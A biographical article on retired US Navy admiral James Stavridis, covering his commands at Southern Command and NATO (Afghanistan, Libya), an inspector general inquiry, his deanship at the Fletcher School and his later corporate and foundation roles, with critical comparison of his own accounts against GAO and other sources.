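# James Stavridis: naval officer, NATO commander, dean and author

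## From the Naval Academy to Southern Command, 1972–2009

James Stavridis (born 1955) is a retired four-star US Navy admiral. He led US Southern Command, the headquarters for American forces in Latin America and the Caribbean, from 2006 to 2009, and then commanded NATO's military operations until 2013. Since leaving the Navy, he has been a university dean, an investment executive, a television analyst and a novelist.

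The Navy calls its admirals flag officers. A rear admiral (lower half) wears one star, a rear admiral two, a vice admiral three and an admiral four. Some of the biggest jobs for a four-star officer are outside his own service. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit, train and equip people, while the combatant commands run wars. Each command directs forces from all the services in one region, or for one function such as special operations, and answers to the secretary of defense. Southern Command is one of the regional commands.

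### Ships, law and staff work

Stavridis, the son of a Marine Corps colonel, left high school in Arizona in 1972 and graduated from the US Naval Academy at Annapolis in 1976. He became a surface warfare officer, serving on surface ships rather than in submarines or aircraft. Such officers advance in a fairly fixed order, from running a department aboard ship to serving as executive officer (second in command), then commanding a ship and later a group of ships. Stavridis was operations officer of the cruiser Valley Forge when the ship was new, and later executive officer of the cruiser Antietam. From 1993 to 1995 he commanded the destroyer USS Barry, with deployments to Haiti, Bosnia and the Persian Gulf. According to the biography on his website, *Admiral Jim Stavridis, USN (Ret)*, he won the Battenberg Cup for commanding the top ship in the Atlantic Fleet.

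His book about that ship, *Destroyer Captain*, came out in 2008. In it he describes how Turkey expelled his grandfather, a Greek schoolteacher, in the early 1920s, and how he later commanded an American destroyer that visited Smyrna (now İzmir), the port his grandfather had left, during a NATO exercise. In 1998 he took Destroyer Squadron 21 to the Persian Gulf. From 2002 to 2004 he led the Enterprise Carrier Strike Group, an aircraft carrier with its escorts. According to The Washington Institute, the group conducted combat operations from the Gulf in support of the wars in both Iraq and Afghanistan.

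Stavridis combined sea duty with an academic career, which few ship captains do. He earned a master's degree in 1983 and a doctorate in 1984 at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, a graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University, where he later became dean. He later wrote in the foreword to a Fletcher School primer that his dissertation was on the law of the sea. This matches an April 1984 text in the Tufts library, *Marine Technology Transfer and the Law of the Sea*, which has the same title as an article he published in the *Naval War College Review* in 1983.

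The subject was very new. Delegates from 117 countries had signed the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea in Jamaica in December 1982, after more than nine years of negotiation. The treaty covers territorial waters, fishing, the passage of warships through straits and the mining of the deep seabed. Stavridis chose to write about technology transfer, which concerns how poorer countries get the equipment and know-how to share in ocean resources, well before he had any command that dealt with bargaining between rich and poor states. The issue was in dispute at the time. The United States had refused to sign the treaty, partly because the Reagan administration objected to rules that would have required companies to hand over seabed-mining technology.

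He graduated with distinction from the National War College in 1992. Ashore, he also worked as a long-range planner for the chief of naval operations, the Navy's top admiral, and for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he led Deep Blue, a small Navy group that looked for new ways to use the fleet against terrorists. *Admiral Jim Stavridis, USN (Ret)* describes the group as the Navy's "premier operational think tank for innovation", which is Stavridis's own description.

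In 2004 Stavridis became senior military assistant to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The assistant works beside the secretary every day, travels with him and relays his questions to the uniformed staff. Stavridis held the job as a vice admiral, and by his own account he went straight from one star to three that year. The new post probably explains the jump. His work in the job is hard to judge because the assistant gives advice in private.

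Much of what is in print about these years originally came from Stavridis himself. The short official biographies repeat one another. The Naval Institute Press published the only full-length biography, Stanley Carpenter's *Admiral James Stavridis* (2024). The press is part of the US Naval Institute, whose board Stavridis used to chair, and it recommends his story as an example for future leaders. Its page for the book also describes him as the child of Greek immigrants, though his father's parents were the ones who immigrated. These problems don't make the record of his postings doubtful, but praise of his performance in them needs some discounting.

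### What Southern Command was for

Stavridis took over Southern Command in Miami on 19 October 2006, the first naval officer to hold the post. Every commander since the headquarters took its present form in 1963 had been a general. One likely reason is that the command was based in Panama for most of that time and dealt mainly with armies. The tradition seems odd because only two of the region's 31 countries have no coast, and much of the command's daily work, such as tracking drug boats, happens at sea.

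Stavridis thought the job had little to do with war. In *Partnership for the Americas* (2010), his book about the command, he argued that the region faced no conventional military threat and would not face one in the foreseeable future. Its problems were poverty, corruption, gangs, drug trafficking and natural disasters. By his figures, nearly a third of the population lived on less than two dollars a day, and the richest fifth earned 20 times as much as the poorest fifth. He believed these conditions helped traffickers and terrorists recruit, and that military force could not remove them. He spoke of launching ideas instead of missiles, and thought the command's main work should be to build up the region's own police, armies and emergency services and to earn goodwill.

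Stavridis wasn't always relaxed about threats, though. In the same book he calls Latin America and the Caribbean increasingly likely bases for terrorist attacks on the United States, and he suspected the Lebanese group Hezbollah of keeping a support network there. His evidence on drugs is weaker than it looks. He reports that US and allied forces seized nearly 730 tons of cocaine between 2006 and 2009, but seizures can rise because patrols improve or because more cocaine is moving. He also concedes that American demand stayed strong and that traffickers kept finding new routes.

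The best-known part of the program was the voyage of USNS Comfort, a Navy hospital ship that visited 12 countries between June and October 2007. Stavridis reports more than 385,000 "patient treatments", plus 1,170 surgeries and 17,700 livestock vaccinations. *Defense Management* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives 98,658 patients. The GAO figure, which also came from Southern Command, covers only basic medical examinations and treatments. It leaves out surgery, dentistry, eye tests and spectacles, and a person who received several of these services could be counted several times in the larger total.

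The gap matters for anyone comparing one year with the next, because Stavridis changes his unit along the way.

| Voyage | Stavridis | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort, 2007 | more than 385,000 "patient treatments" | 98,658 patients |
| Boxer and Kearsarge, 2008 | more than 65,000 treatments and 145,000 patients | 71,000 patients |
| Comfort, 2009 | more than 100,000 patients seen | 100,049 patients |

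On his figures the Comfort's second voyage looks like a steep decline. On GAO's it was slightly bigger than the first.

Neither count measures whether anyone was healthier a year later, although GAO notes that the crews arranged follow-up care with local doctors. Stavridis cites a change in opinion as a result. After the 2009 voyage, researchers from the Center for Naval Analyses polled people in the countries visited, and 62 percent reported a better view of the United States. The poll is real evidence of goodwill, but a poll after one visit can't show how long the goodwill lasted.

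In July 2008 the Navy re-established the Fourth Fleet, its fleet for the waters around Latin America, at Mayport, Florida, under Rear Admiral Joseph Kernan. In 2010 GAO counted 152 Defense Department personnel at the command's naval headquarters there. Stavridis writes in his preface that the history of American intervention and "gunboat diplomacy" in the region was still an obstacle. To illustrate the fleet's work, he describes Kernan carrying bags of rice ashore in Port-au-Prince after the storms of 2008 wrecked much of Haiti. The Kearsarge had broken off a planned visit to Colombia to deliver 3.3 million pounds of supplies to Haiti.

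### Colombia and Guantánamo

The happiest day of Stavridis's command, and by his account one of the most satisfying of his career, was 2 July 2008, when Colombian soldiers freed 15 hostages from the FARC. This Marxist guerrilla army had fought the government since 1964 and relied increasingly on cocaine and kidnapping for money. Three of the hostages, Marc Gonsalves, Keith Stansell and Thomas Howes, were American contractors who had been held for 1,967 days.

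Stavridis gives the Colombian military "complete credit" for the raid, but he also calls it the culmination of almost ten years of effort by Congress, Southern Command and others as well as Colombia. By his account, the American contribution came in the years beforehand, through the aid program known as Plan Colombia. He puts the program at $5 billion over ten years, with fewer than 800 US troops in the country at any time. Over roughly that period the FARC shrank from about 18,000 fighters to about 9,000, and homicides fell by 40 percent from their 2002 level. He saw this as a model of how a small group of advisers can help a country beat an insurgency.

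His case is good, but he reads all the evidence in its favor. He mentions that Colombia had dismissed 27 army officers and sergeants, including three generals, for breaches of human rights procedure, and takes this as proof that the government meant to clean up the army. The dismissals are just as much evidence of such breaches in an army that the United States had been training. The crime figures come from the Colombian defense ministry and the American embassy, both of which had reason to want the program to look successful.

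Southern Command also ran the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. The task force there held and interrogated prisoners and supported the military commissions that were to try them. It was the largest unit under the command, with 1,726 personnel listed by GAO in 2010, more than twice the number at the Miami headquarters and over three times the number at the drug-tracking center in Key West. In the preface to *Partnership for the Americas*, Stavridis describes the job in terms of drug interdiction, exercises, disaster relief and hospital ships. He does not mention the camp there or in the long list of memories that ends the book. The omission is understandable in a book about his own ideas, since the secretary of defense and the White House set detention policy, but a reader who had only the book would get a lopsided idea of what the command's people did.

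### The new headquarters and the Haiti earthquake

Stavridis quickly concluded that soldiers alone were the wrong staff to deal with drugs, poverty and storms. Planning for a new kind of headquarters began in October 2006, the month he arrived. The secretary of defense approved it in September 2007, and it was fully in place by October 2008.

Most American joint headquarters divide their staff into numbered departments: J1 for personnel, J2 for intelligence, J3 for operations, J4 for logistics, J5 for plans, and J6 for communications. Stavridis replaced these with three directorates named after goals (Security and Intelligence, Stability, and Partnering) and three that supported them (Policy and Strategy, Resources and Assessments, and Enterprise Support). Civilians from other agencies took jobs inside the structure instead of visiting as liaison officers. An adviser from the US Agency for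 International Development (USAID), for instance, ran a division of the Partnering Directorate with a staff of civilians and soldiers. The commander now had two deputies, a military officer and a senior diplomat from the State Department.

The two accounts differ on the diplomat's authority. Stavridis describes the diplomat as one of two deputy commanders, with all the authority of that position. According to GAO, only the military deputy could exercise command or stand in for the commander, while the civilian advised on foreign policy, oversaw regional strategy and dealt with the embassies.

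GAO's auditors started work in April 2009 and interviewed the staff in Miami that June, when the new structure was running normally. They liked much of what they found. Officials from other agencies told them that constantly sharing information built trust. The number of charities aboard the medical voyages had grown from three in 2007 to more than twenty in 2009.

Then, on 12 January 2010, about half a year after Stavridis had left for NATO, an earthquake devastated Haiti. The relief operation peaked at more than 20,000 US military personnel. Southern Command officials called it the largest disaster relief effort the Defense Department had ever conducted. The auditors went back to Miami in April to see how the headquarters had coped, and what GAO reported was mostly bad news for the design:

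- Nobody had the job of planning the middle distance, from about 30 days to a year ahead, which is where most of a relief operation lies.
- Logistics had lost its own department and sat inside Enterprise Support, so the staff struggled to plan supply, transport and engineering on the scale that Haiti needed.
- The task force in Haiti had a traditional staff, and so did the command's other units. People in the field could not easily tell whom to call in Miami.
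- The headquarters had only about 85 percent of its authorized staff of 960 and no plan for absorbing reinforcements. More than 500 came anyway, and many didn't at first understand where they fitted.

Within his first week, Stavridis's successor restored the numbered departments. He kept the Partnering Directorate, relabeled J9, along with the civilian deputy and the agency officials who held jobs on the staff.

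One part of the scheme worked as Stavridis had hoped. Forty people from seven agencies and four international organizations joined the planning without difficulty, which officials attributed to relationships the Partnering Directorate had already built. Some officials in Miami disliked the reversal. They told the auditors that the command was now organizing itself around a crisis that comes once every four or five years, at the expense of its work the rest of the time.

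Bringing in civilians caused less of the trouble than the quick reversal suggests. The missing reinforcement plan and the empty desks would have hurt a traditional headquarters too. The decision to bury logistics in the organization chart was separate from the decision to bring in a diplomat. US Africa Command, which had a directorate structure much like Southern Command's, kept a directorate for operations and logistics. Stavridis can be faulted for replacing a layout that every American staff officer knows with one that only his own people knew. This matters little on an ordinary day but causes serious problems when 500 people arrive from outside the command.

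Stavridis's own account, *Partnership for the Americas*, doesn't address this, though it came out in November 2010, ten months after the earthquake and four months after GAO's report. He had updated the text to mention the Comfort's mission to Haiti that year. Yet the chapters on the reorganization still describe the new directorates as if they were in place, contrast them with the old numbered ones, "suited solely for military operations", and offer the new structure as a possible model for other commands. He says he can't call the design final or definitively correct, but adds that it had made the command "definitively more effective and responsive" than three years earlier. GAO's evidence supports that claim for everyday cooperation but suggests the opposite for a large emergency.

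### Soldiers doing civilians' work

A broader complaint is that all this militarizes foreign policy. Stavridis reports two versions of it but doesn't name anyone who makes either. Some critics say that only neutral groups should give aid, because an army that hands out medicine is always after something, such as bases, access or "hearts and minds". Others want the military to stick to fighting and think that money spent on clinics is wasted.

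He tells the second group that the sums are tiny by Pentagon standards. A humanitarian voyage to Southeast Asia cost about $20 million, which analysts put at a tenth of the daily cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He concedes to the first group that influence is a benefit of such missions but denies that it's the main purpose. He is less careful elsewhere in the chapter, where he praises the medical voyages as a lasting counterweight to anti-American messages and credits them with advancing the command's own messaging, claims that would trouble a charity concerned about its neutrality.

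"We must not militarize foreign policy," Stavridis wrote, adding that the armed forces had no wish to become "the Peace Corps with guns". He argued that the State Department should lead diplomacy and USAID should lead development, with civilians doing the planning in every situation short of direct combat. He wanted Congress to give both agencies more people and money.

The civilian agencies did not have enough staff. Stavridis cites figures showing that the State Department's office for rebuilding broken states had fewer than 100 staff when the Pentagon had assigned tens of thousands of people to similar work. GAO found that Southern Command and Africa Command both got fewer civilian officials than they wanted because the other agencies could not spare them. In that situation, whoever has the ships and planners tends to end up in charge, whatever the commander intends. Stavridis also welcomed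 a law that let the Pentagon train and equip foreign forces out of its own budget, with the State Department's consent, even though it moves money toward the Pentagon, the direction he said he opposed.

Lieutenant General Ken Keen, who commanded the task force in Haiti, came to much the same view. As the last of the troops prepared to leave, he said in Stars and Stripes' *After Haiti earthquake a call for more military disaster planning* that the country needed more civilian capacity for disasters, and that search and rescue was not the military's role. The officers doing this work and the people who object to it agree on more than one might expect. They disagree about what to do while the civilian agencies are still small, and Stavridis would send the ship.

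Stavridis wanted to balance military force with diplomacy, aid and persuasion, an approach he called smart power. He didn't coin the phrase, which the Obama administration was using freely by 2009. USNI Blog's *Stavridis On Health Diplomacy* called his book more a manifesto for soft power, the persuasive half of that balance, than a command memoir. He kept making the case after he moved to NATO, and it reached its widest audience through a 2012 TED talk on security, which has had more than a million views according to *Admiral Jim Stavridis, USN (Ret)*.

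## Command of NATO operations, 2009–2013

On 2 July 2009, Stavridis became NATO's sixteenth Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), a job that depends on the persuasion he believed in. The SACEUR commands NATO's military operations from a headquarters near Mons, Belgium, and also leads US European Command, the combatant command for American forces in Europe, from Stuttgart. Every SACEUR since Dwight Eisenhower in 1951 has been an American. Stavridis's predecessors came from the Army, the Air Force and, once, the Marines. He called his memoir of the post *The Accidental Admiral* (2014) because he was the first Navy officer to hold it.

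### How the job works

The two posts carry very different powers. At European Command, as in Miami, Stavridis gave orders to American units and answered to the Pentagon. As SACEUR he took political direction from the North Atlantic Council, where each member state (28 at the time) has an ambassador. The Council approves a proposal when no government objects, without taking a vote. One reluctant ally can therefore stop a plan, though more often the others soften it until that ally drops its objection.

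To start an operation, the Council asks for military advice, and SACEUR's staff drafts a plan with a list of the forces it needs. The Military Committee, whose members represent the national defense chiefs, comments on the draft. If the ambassadors approve the plan, governments then offer troops, ships and aircraft to fill the list. NATO owns very little equipment apart from a fleet of radar planes, so if no government offers helicopters, the operation has to go without them. Governments can also attach caveats, which are rules about where their soldiers may go and what they may do there.

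A SACEUR therefore spends much of his time asking for things. Harvard's case study of Stavridis as SACEUR is titled *Hearts and Minds: Admiral Jim Stavridis on the Art of Wrangling NATO*.

At his confirmation hearing on 2 June 2009, Stavridis named NATO's operations as a major challenge. NATO Monitor's *Senate Confirms Stravridis as SACEUR* (2009) quotes his list: the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan, the peacekeeping force in Kosovo, and two naval missions, Active Endeavour and Allied Protector. Most of the senators' questions were about Afghanistan. Stars and Stripes (2009) reported that they criticized the allies for sending fewer combat troops than promised, and that Stavridis vowed to make allied cooperation there his top priority. He said NATO's handling of the war would "bleed over into the future of the alliance". But he also suggested "asking our allies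 to do what they are willing to do", and accepting that there were places they would not go.

That was a modest promise and probably a realistic one, since a new SACEUR who demanded combat battalions from unwilling parliaments would have got very few. The Senate confirmed Stavridis unanimously on 10 June. It confirmed Lieutenant General Stanley McChrystal to command ISAF the same day (Miles 2009, *Senate Confirms McChrystal, Stavridis, Fraser Nominations*).

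### Afghanistan

On paper, McChrystal worked for Stavridis. NATO's chain of command ran from the Council to SACEUR, then to a headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands, and then to ISAF in Kabul. But McChrystal also commanded the American forces in Afghanistan, and in that role he answered to US Central Command in Florida, and through it to the secretary of defense and the president. Stavridis had no place in the American chain because Afghanistan lay outside European Command's region.

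The American chain of command mattered more than NATO's. At its peak in 2011, ISAF had about 130,000 troops from nearly 50 countries, and some 90,000 of them were American. President Obama decided in December 2009 to send 30,000 more American troops, dismissed McChrystal in June 2010, and announced in June 2011 that the extra troops would start coming home. SACEUR had authority over none of these decisions. Washington also chose McChrystal and the three American generals who succeeded him in Kabul during Stavridis's term.

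Stavridis's own task was to keep the other countries contributing troops. Days after Obama's announcement, NATO said that 25 countries would provide about 7,000 more troops, although some of these were already there and would stay longer. The Dutch government fell in February 2010 in a dispute over extending its mission, and Dutch combat troops left that August. Canada ended its combat role in 2011. Domestic politics decided both departures, so they are weak evidence of Stavridis's skill as a persuader.

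At a summit in Lisbon in November 2010, the allies agreed to hand the lead for security to Afghan forces, one group of districts and provinces at a time. The handover would start in 2011 and cover the whole country by the end of 2014, after which NATO would train and advise. The plan required a much larger Afghan army and police, with a target of 352,000 people. It also required foreign instructors, whom allies were often more willing to send than infantry.

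The handover happened on schedule. Afghan forces took the lead nationwide in June 2013, a month after Stavridis left, and ISAF closed at the end of 2014. The Afghan state fell on 15 August 2021, when the Taliban entered Kabul after an offensive in which many army units surrendered or went home.

It is hard to say how much of this counts against the commanders of 2009 to 2013. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, which audited American spending there, concluded in 2022 that the most important cause of the army's collapse was the American decision to withdraw soldiers and contractors. That decision came out of the Trump administration's 2020 agreement with the Taliban, and President Biden carried it through. On that view, the decisive choices came long after Stavridis had retired. But the Inspector General also found that the United States had built an army that could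 not function without American air support, foreign mechanics and imported logistics. Much of that army was built in Stavridis's time, under a NATO training mission that began in November 2009.

I would give the second finding more weight when judging the military. A headcount of 352,000 was easy to report at a summit, but it measured recruitment and could not show whether a unit would fight after the aircraft and contractors left. Stavridis shares responsibility for this with the generals in Kabul, the Pentagon and the governments that set the deadline, but his share is smaller because he didn't control the money or the design of the force.

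### Libya

The Libyan war began in February 2011 as an uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. On 17 March, as his forces closed in on the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1973. It authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, set up a no-fly zone and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted for it, and Russia, China, India, Brazil and Germany abstained.

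American, French and British forces began the strikes on 19 March. US Africa Command, whose region includes Libya, ran the American part under General Carter Ham. NATO took over the whole campaign on 31 March and called it Unified Protector. A Canadian, Lieutenant General Charles Bouchard, ran it day to day from Naples under Stavridis. Ham and Stavridis later appeared together before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012).

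Two days before the takeover, Stavridis told a Senate hearing that intelligence had picked up "flickers" of al-Qaeda and Hezbollah among the rebels, though he thought their leaders were responsible people. The remark made headlines because NATO was about to begin bombing, in effect in support of the rebels. The hearing transcript appears under the wrong title, as U.S. Strategic Command's *House Armed Services Subcommittee, Strategic Forces Testimony* (2011).

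The operation ended on 31 October, eleven days after rebels captured and killed Gaddafi. By NATO's count, its aircraft had flown more than 26,500 sorties, including about 9,700 strike sorties, which were flights sent to find and attack targets. Many of these returned without dropping anything.

In *NATO's Victory in Libya*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2012, Stavridis and Ivo Daalder, the American ambassador to NATO, called the campaign a model intervention. They wrote that the alliance had responded quickly, saved tens of thousands of lives, and given the opposition the time and space to overthrow a dictator. It had lost nobody to enemy action, and the campaign had cost the United States $1.1 billion, far less than the wars in Iraq or Afghanistan. France and Britain had flown more than 40 percent of the sorties.

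In the article, Daalder and Stavridis were franker about NATO's weaknesses than its title suggests. Only half of the 28 allies contributed forces. The United States supplied about three-quarters of the refueling aircraft and a similar share of the intelligence and surveillance, without which the European jets could not have kept up the campaign. Daalder and Stavridis warned that the allies might be unable to repeat the operation if they kept cutting their defense budgets. Still, they were two of the officials most responsible for the campaign, and they were assessing it five months after it ended.

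**Civilian deaths.** A UN commission of inquiry reported in March 2012 that NATO's campaign had been highly precise and that NATO had plainly tried to avoid killing civilians. It also found that five of the 20 airstrikes it examined had killed a total of 60 civilians. Human Rights Watch, in *Unacknowledged Deaths* (2012), counted 72 civilian dead in eight strikes, a third of them children. The two counts overlap, so they can't be added. Both are low for a seven-month air war, which supports the claim of precision. Human Rights Watch mainly objected to NATO's refusal to investigate the deaths properly or compensate families.

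This complaint applies to the military command more directly than any other, because Stavridis's subordinates chose the targets and held the cockpit video and strike records. The lack of troops on the ground made it hard to check bomb sites during the war, but it didn't prevent a serious review afterward. Governments share the blame because they were responsible for deciding on compensation.

Russia, China and others complained, with some justification, that a mission to protect civilians had turned into one to remove Gaddafi. NATO went on attacking his forces long after the threat to Benghazi had passed, and while the rebels were advancing. In April 2011 Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that NATO had to continue operations while Gaddafi was in power. NATO replied that his troops remained a danger to civilians wherever they were fighting. That reading of the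 resolution is arguable, but it left very little that the alliance could not attack. Daalder and Stavridis weakened NATO's argument by listing Gaddafi's overthrow among the campaign's successes.

The leaders of three governments publicly set that aim, and the Council approved the operation's goals. A SACEUR who thought the mandate was being stretched could have said so or resigned, but could not have changed the policy.

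Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, disputed the claim that NATO's intervention in Libya saved lives in *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?* (*International Security*, 2013). He argued that Gaddafi's forces had not been targeting civilians indiscriminately, that Gaddafi had offered amnesty to rebels who laid down their arms, and that the government was within days of winning when the bombing started. He estimated that the intervention made the war about six times longer and the death toll at least seven times higher. It also let weapons and fighters spill into Mali.

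The disagreement depends on what would have happened in Benghazi without the intervention, which nobody can know. Kuperman has to assume that Gaddafi, who had promised to show his enemies no mercy, would have stopped killing once he had won, but this at least has some support in how Gaddafi's troops behaved in the towns they had already retaken. Daalder and Stavridis have to assume a massacre on a scale that the troops had not carried out in those towns. In 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the British government had failed to establish how real the threat to civilians was.

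Events after 2011 damaged the "model" label more than any article did. Militias refused to disarm. By 2014 Libya had two rival governments and a second civil war, and in 2016 Obama said that failing to plan for the aftermath was probably his worst mistake as president. NATO had no orders to stay. The resolution ruled out an occupation, the allies didn't want to send troops, and Libya's new leaders didn't ask for any. Stavridis can be held responsible for declaring victory so early, but not for the lack of a peacekeeping force, which no government offered him.

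### Pirates, Kosovo and Syria

NATO's smaller operations went more smoothly. In August 2009 the alliance replaced Allied Protector with a longer counter-piracy mission, Ocean Shield, off the Horn of Africa. The International Maritime Bureau, which tracks attacks on shipping, attributed 237 attacks to Somali pirates in 2011 and 15 in 2013. NATO shared the patrols with the European Union, an American-led coalition and several national navies, including China's and Russia's. Shipowners had also started putting armed guards aboard, which probably helped reduce attacks as much as the warships did.

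In Kosovo, NATO had about 14,000 peacekeepers when Stavridis arrived and fewer than 6,000 by 2011. That July, fighting broke out over border posts in the Serb-majority north. NATO sent in its reserve battalion and put off further cuts.

In October 2012, during Syria's civil war, Syrian shells killed five people in a Turkish border town. Turkey then asked NATO for help with air defense, and the Council agreed that December. The United States, Germany and the Netherlands each sent two batteries of Patriot missiles, which can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles, and placed them under Stavridis's command. The allies insisted that the batteries were there only to defend Turkey. Stavridis told senators in March 2013 that planners were looking at a range of other operations, but the Council never ordered any of them.

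### The inspector general's inquiry

In early 2011 the Pentagon's inspector general received an anonymous complaint about Stavridis's travel and other matters. The inspector general finished the investigation report on 3 May 2012, and his office's *FOIA Reading Room* lists a redacted version. The Associated Press described the findings that November in a story carried by Fox News (2012).

Investigators reviewed more than 150 trips and questioned four. They found against Stavridis on one, a military flight to Dijon, France, for a wine society dinner. They accepted that his presence might have helped NATO and the United States but judged the benefits mainly social and cultural, and said he should have asked permission. According to Fox News, they added that he would probably have received it.

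Most of the other findings concerned paperwork and money. Stavridis had repaid the government for flights his wife took with him, but the report questioned whether he had paid the right amounts. He had put official expenses on his personal credit card. His wife had used government transport for unofficial purposes, which he said his predecessors had described as normal. He had also failed to report several gifts, including two guns and two expensive pens. He later gave the guns to NATO's military headquarters and the National Defense University. He used the pens for a while before giving them to the university.

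Stavridis acknowledged "administrative shortfalls" and said his office had corrected them months earlier. He wrote that he had paid at least $13,000 for his family's travel and that they had taken only seats that would otherwise have been empty. He also said that in Dijon he had given a speech in uniform and spent several hours with France's chief of defense.

Navy Secretary Ray Mabus ruled on the report in a memorandum dated 11 September 2012. He accepted Stavridis's account of Dijon and found that Stavridis "never attempted to use his public office for private gain" and had not committed personal misconduct. Mabus attributed the remaining problems to "poor attention to administrative detail" by the staff. His only action was to talk to Stavridis about supervising them better. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Report Finds Commander Of U.S. Forces In Europe Violated Travel Regulations* (2012)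 mistakenly credits the inspector general with the "private gain" finding.

Mabus overruled the inspector general on Dijon but did not dispute the other findings, which he treated as minor and settled. On the evidence, that seems fair. The Navy's spokesman, Rear Admiral John Kirby, therefore slightly overstated the outcome when he told Time that Stavridis "was cleared of any wrongdoing".

The inquiry itself hurt Stavridis's career more than its findings did. In 2011 he was a leading candidate for chief of naval operations, and many people saw him as a future chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the Associated Press, Defense Secretary Robert Gates and other leaders decided not to recommend him for the Navy post while rumors about the investigation were circulating. The inspector general did not reach any conclusions until about a year later. Time wrote that a "picayune bookkeeping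 snafu" had ended a good officer's career too soon. Gates later praised *The Accidental Admiral* and called Stavridis one of the most forward-thinking officers of his generation.

Stavridis held the NATO command for nearly four years, longer than most of his recent predecessors. He handed over U.S. European Command to Air Force General Philip Breedlove in Stuttgart on 10 May 2013, and the NATO command three days later.

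## University dean, investor and television analyst, 2013–2026

On 1 July 2013, seven weeks after giving up the NATO command, Stavridis became the twelfth dean of the Fletcher School, where he had earned his doctorate 29 years earlier. A dean raises money, approves hiring and speaks for the school but can't give orders to tenured professors, and in that respect the job was closer to SACEUR than to Southern Command.

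### The Fletcher School

As the new dean, Stavridis announced a year-long planning effort, Fletcher's first since 2004, in The Fletcher Forum's *An Interview with Fletcher School Dean James G. Stavridis*. He wanted the school to take up emerging subjects such as cyber security, the Arctic and the biosciences, and to expand its distance-learning degrees. He also made the role of women in international relations a theme. He told The Tufts Daily (2014), the student newspaper, that part of his job was to find financial aid for the best students in the world.

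Fletcher's clearest results under Stavridis were in cyber security and gender. In 2017 the school and Tufts's computer science department jointly hired the cyber security scholar Susan Landau to a tenured post. Fletcher also created a field of study in gender analysis. According to Tufts Now's *Fletcher Dean James Stavridis Steps Down* (2018), the number of women in tenured or tenure-track posts almost doubled while he was dean. The university's article gives no figures, so the size of the change is unclear.

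Stavridis also promoted Russian studies. Gerard Sheehan, Fletcher's executive associate dean, recalled in The Tufts Daily's *Stavridis departs Fletcher after five years as dean* (2018) that the school had no Russian-speaking faculty when Stavridis arrived. The school hired Chris Miller, a Russia scholar, and set up a partnership with the Moscow state university that trains many of Russia's diplomats.

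Neither article mentions any work on the Arctic or the biosciences. They also don't mention a master's degree in cyber and international relations, which he created as dean according to Fortinet, a cyber security company on whose board he sits. They do describe a mostly online master's in global business administration, which the school announced as he was leaving. He expected it to bring in hundreds of students and significant revenue, but the first would not enroll until 2019 at the earliest.

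Fletcher raised more than $70 million in Stavridis's five years as dean, nearly double its goal, but this evidently did not meet the need for scholarship money that he had named at the start. Ian Johnstone, the professor who took over as interim dean, told the student paper that some competitors, especially in Europe, cost a quarter or even a tenth as much, and that Fletcher needed substantial scholarship money to keep attracting students.

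Johnstone gave him the most credit for publicity, saying that people who had never heard of Fletcher now knew of it because its dean was on television. A donor had paid for a studio at the school to make such appearances easier. The Tufts Daily's article quotes only university officials and no critics, as might be expected of a farewell article.

### Clinton and Trump, 2016

On 12 July 2016 The New York Times reported that Hillary Clinton's campaign was vetting Stavridis as a possible running mate. The campaign didn't publish its reasons, but it probably valued his NATO experience and his years of promoting smart power, a phrase Clinton had used as secretary of state. Donald Trump was questioning whether the United States should defend allies that spent too little on their own forces, and a former NATO commander could answer him with authority. But Stavridis had never run for office, and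 he joked that his name was too long for a bumper sticker. Clinton chose Tim Kaine, a senator and former governor of Virginia.

President-elect Trump met Stavridis at Trump Tower on 8 December. Stavridis told reporters they had discussed world events and cyber security, and press accounts named him as a possible secretary of state or director of national intelligence. Trump was filling senior posts with retired generals, including James Mattis at the Defense Department. Stavridis, an admiral who had spent four years dealing with allied governments, would have fitted that pattern, and choosing a man Clinton had considered would have looked generous.

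On 13 December Trump named Rex Tillerson, the head of ExxonMobil, as secretary of state. The next day Stavridis said on MSNBC that he would not be joining the administration. It is unclear whether he turned anything down. When he left Fletcher in 2018, he told Tufts Now that he would not rule out a political role in future.

### Carlyle, Rockefeller and the company boards

On 1 June 2018, two months before he stepped down as dean, Stavridis joined Carlyle as an "operating executive", a kind of consultant. Carlyle is a Washington investment firm that uses money from pension funds and other investors to buy companies, improve them and sell them. It has invested in defense contractors for decades. He was one of more than 40 such advisers. His job was to brief executives and deal teams on geopolitics and national security, meet the firm's investors and help the companies it owned.

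He later became Carlyle's vice chair for global affairs. Aon (2024), an insurance broker that appointed him to its board, mistakenly dates that title to 2018. Gingrich 360's *Admiral James Stavridis, USN (Ret)* (2021), a biography from April 2021, still calls him an operating executive. In July 2025 Carlyle (2025) announced that he would become vice chairman of the whole firm on 1 January 2026. The announcement calls this an "expanded role" but describes much the same work, advising on strategy and world affairs. Other executives run the investment businesses.

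In late 2026 he held these posts outside the media:

| Post | Since |
|---|---|
| Vice chairman, Carlyle | January 2026; with the firm since June 2018 |
| Chair of the board, Rockefeller Foundation | June 2021; trustee since 2018 |
| Director, Ankura (consulting) | December 2020 |
| Director, Fortinet (cyber security) | October 2021 |
| Director, Aon (insurance and risk advice) | August 2024 |

The Rockefeller Foundation is one of the oldest large American charities. Its trustees oversee it, and its president runs it day to day. Rajiv Shah, who led USAID during the 2010 Haiti relief operation, became president in 2017. Stavridis's role as chair of the board is consistent with the views on poverty he held in Miami.

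Stavridis sits on Fortinet's board and chairs its cybersecurity committee. He received $284,247 for 2025, including $206,747 in stock, according to the company's annual filing. In March 2026 he owned 16,539 shares, worth about $1.3 million at the stock's year-end 2025 price. Stockholders re-elected him that June with about 92 percent of the votes cast for or against him, according to Boardroom Alpha.

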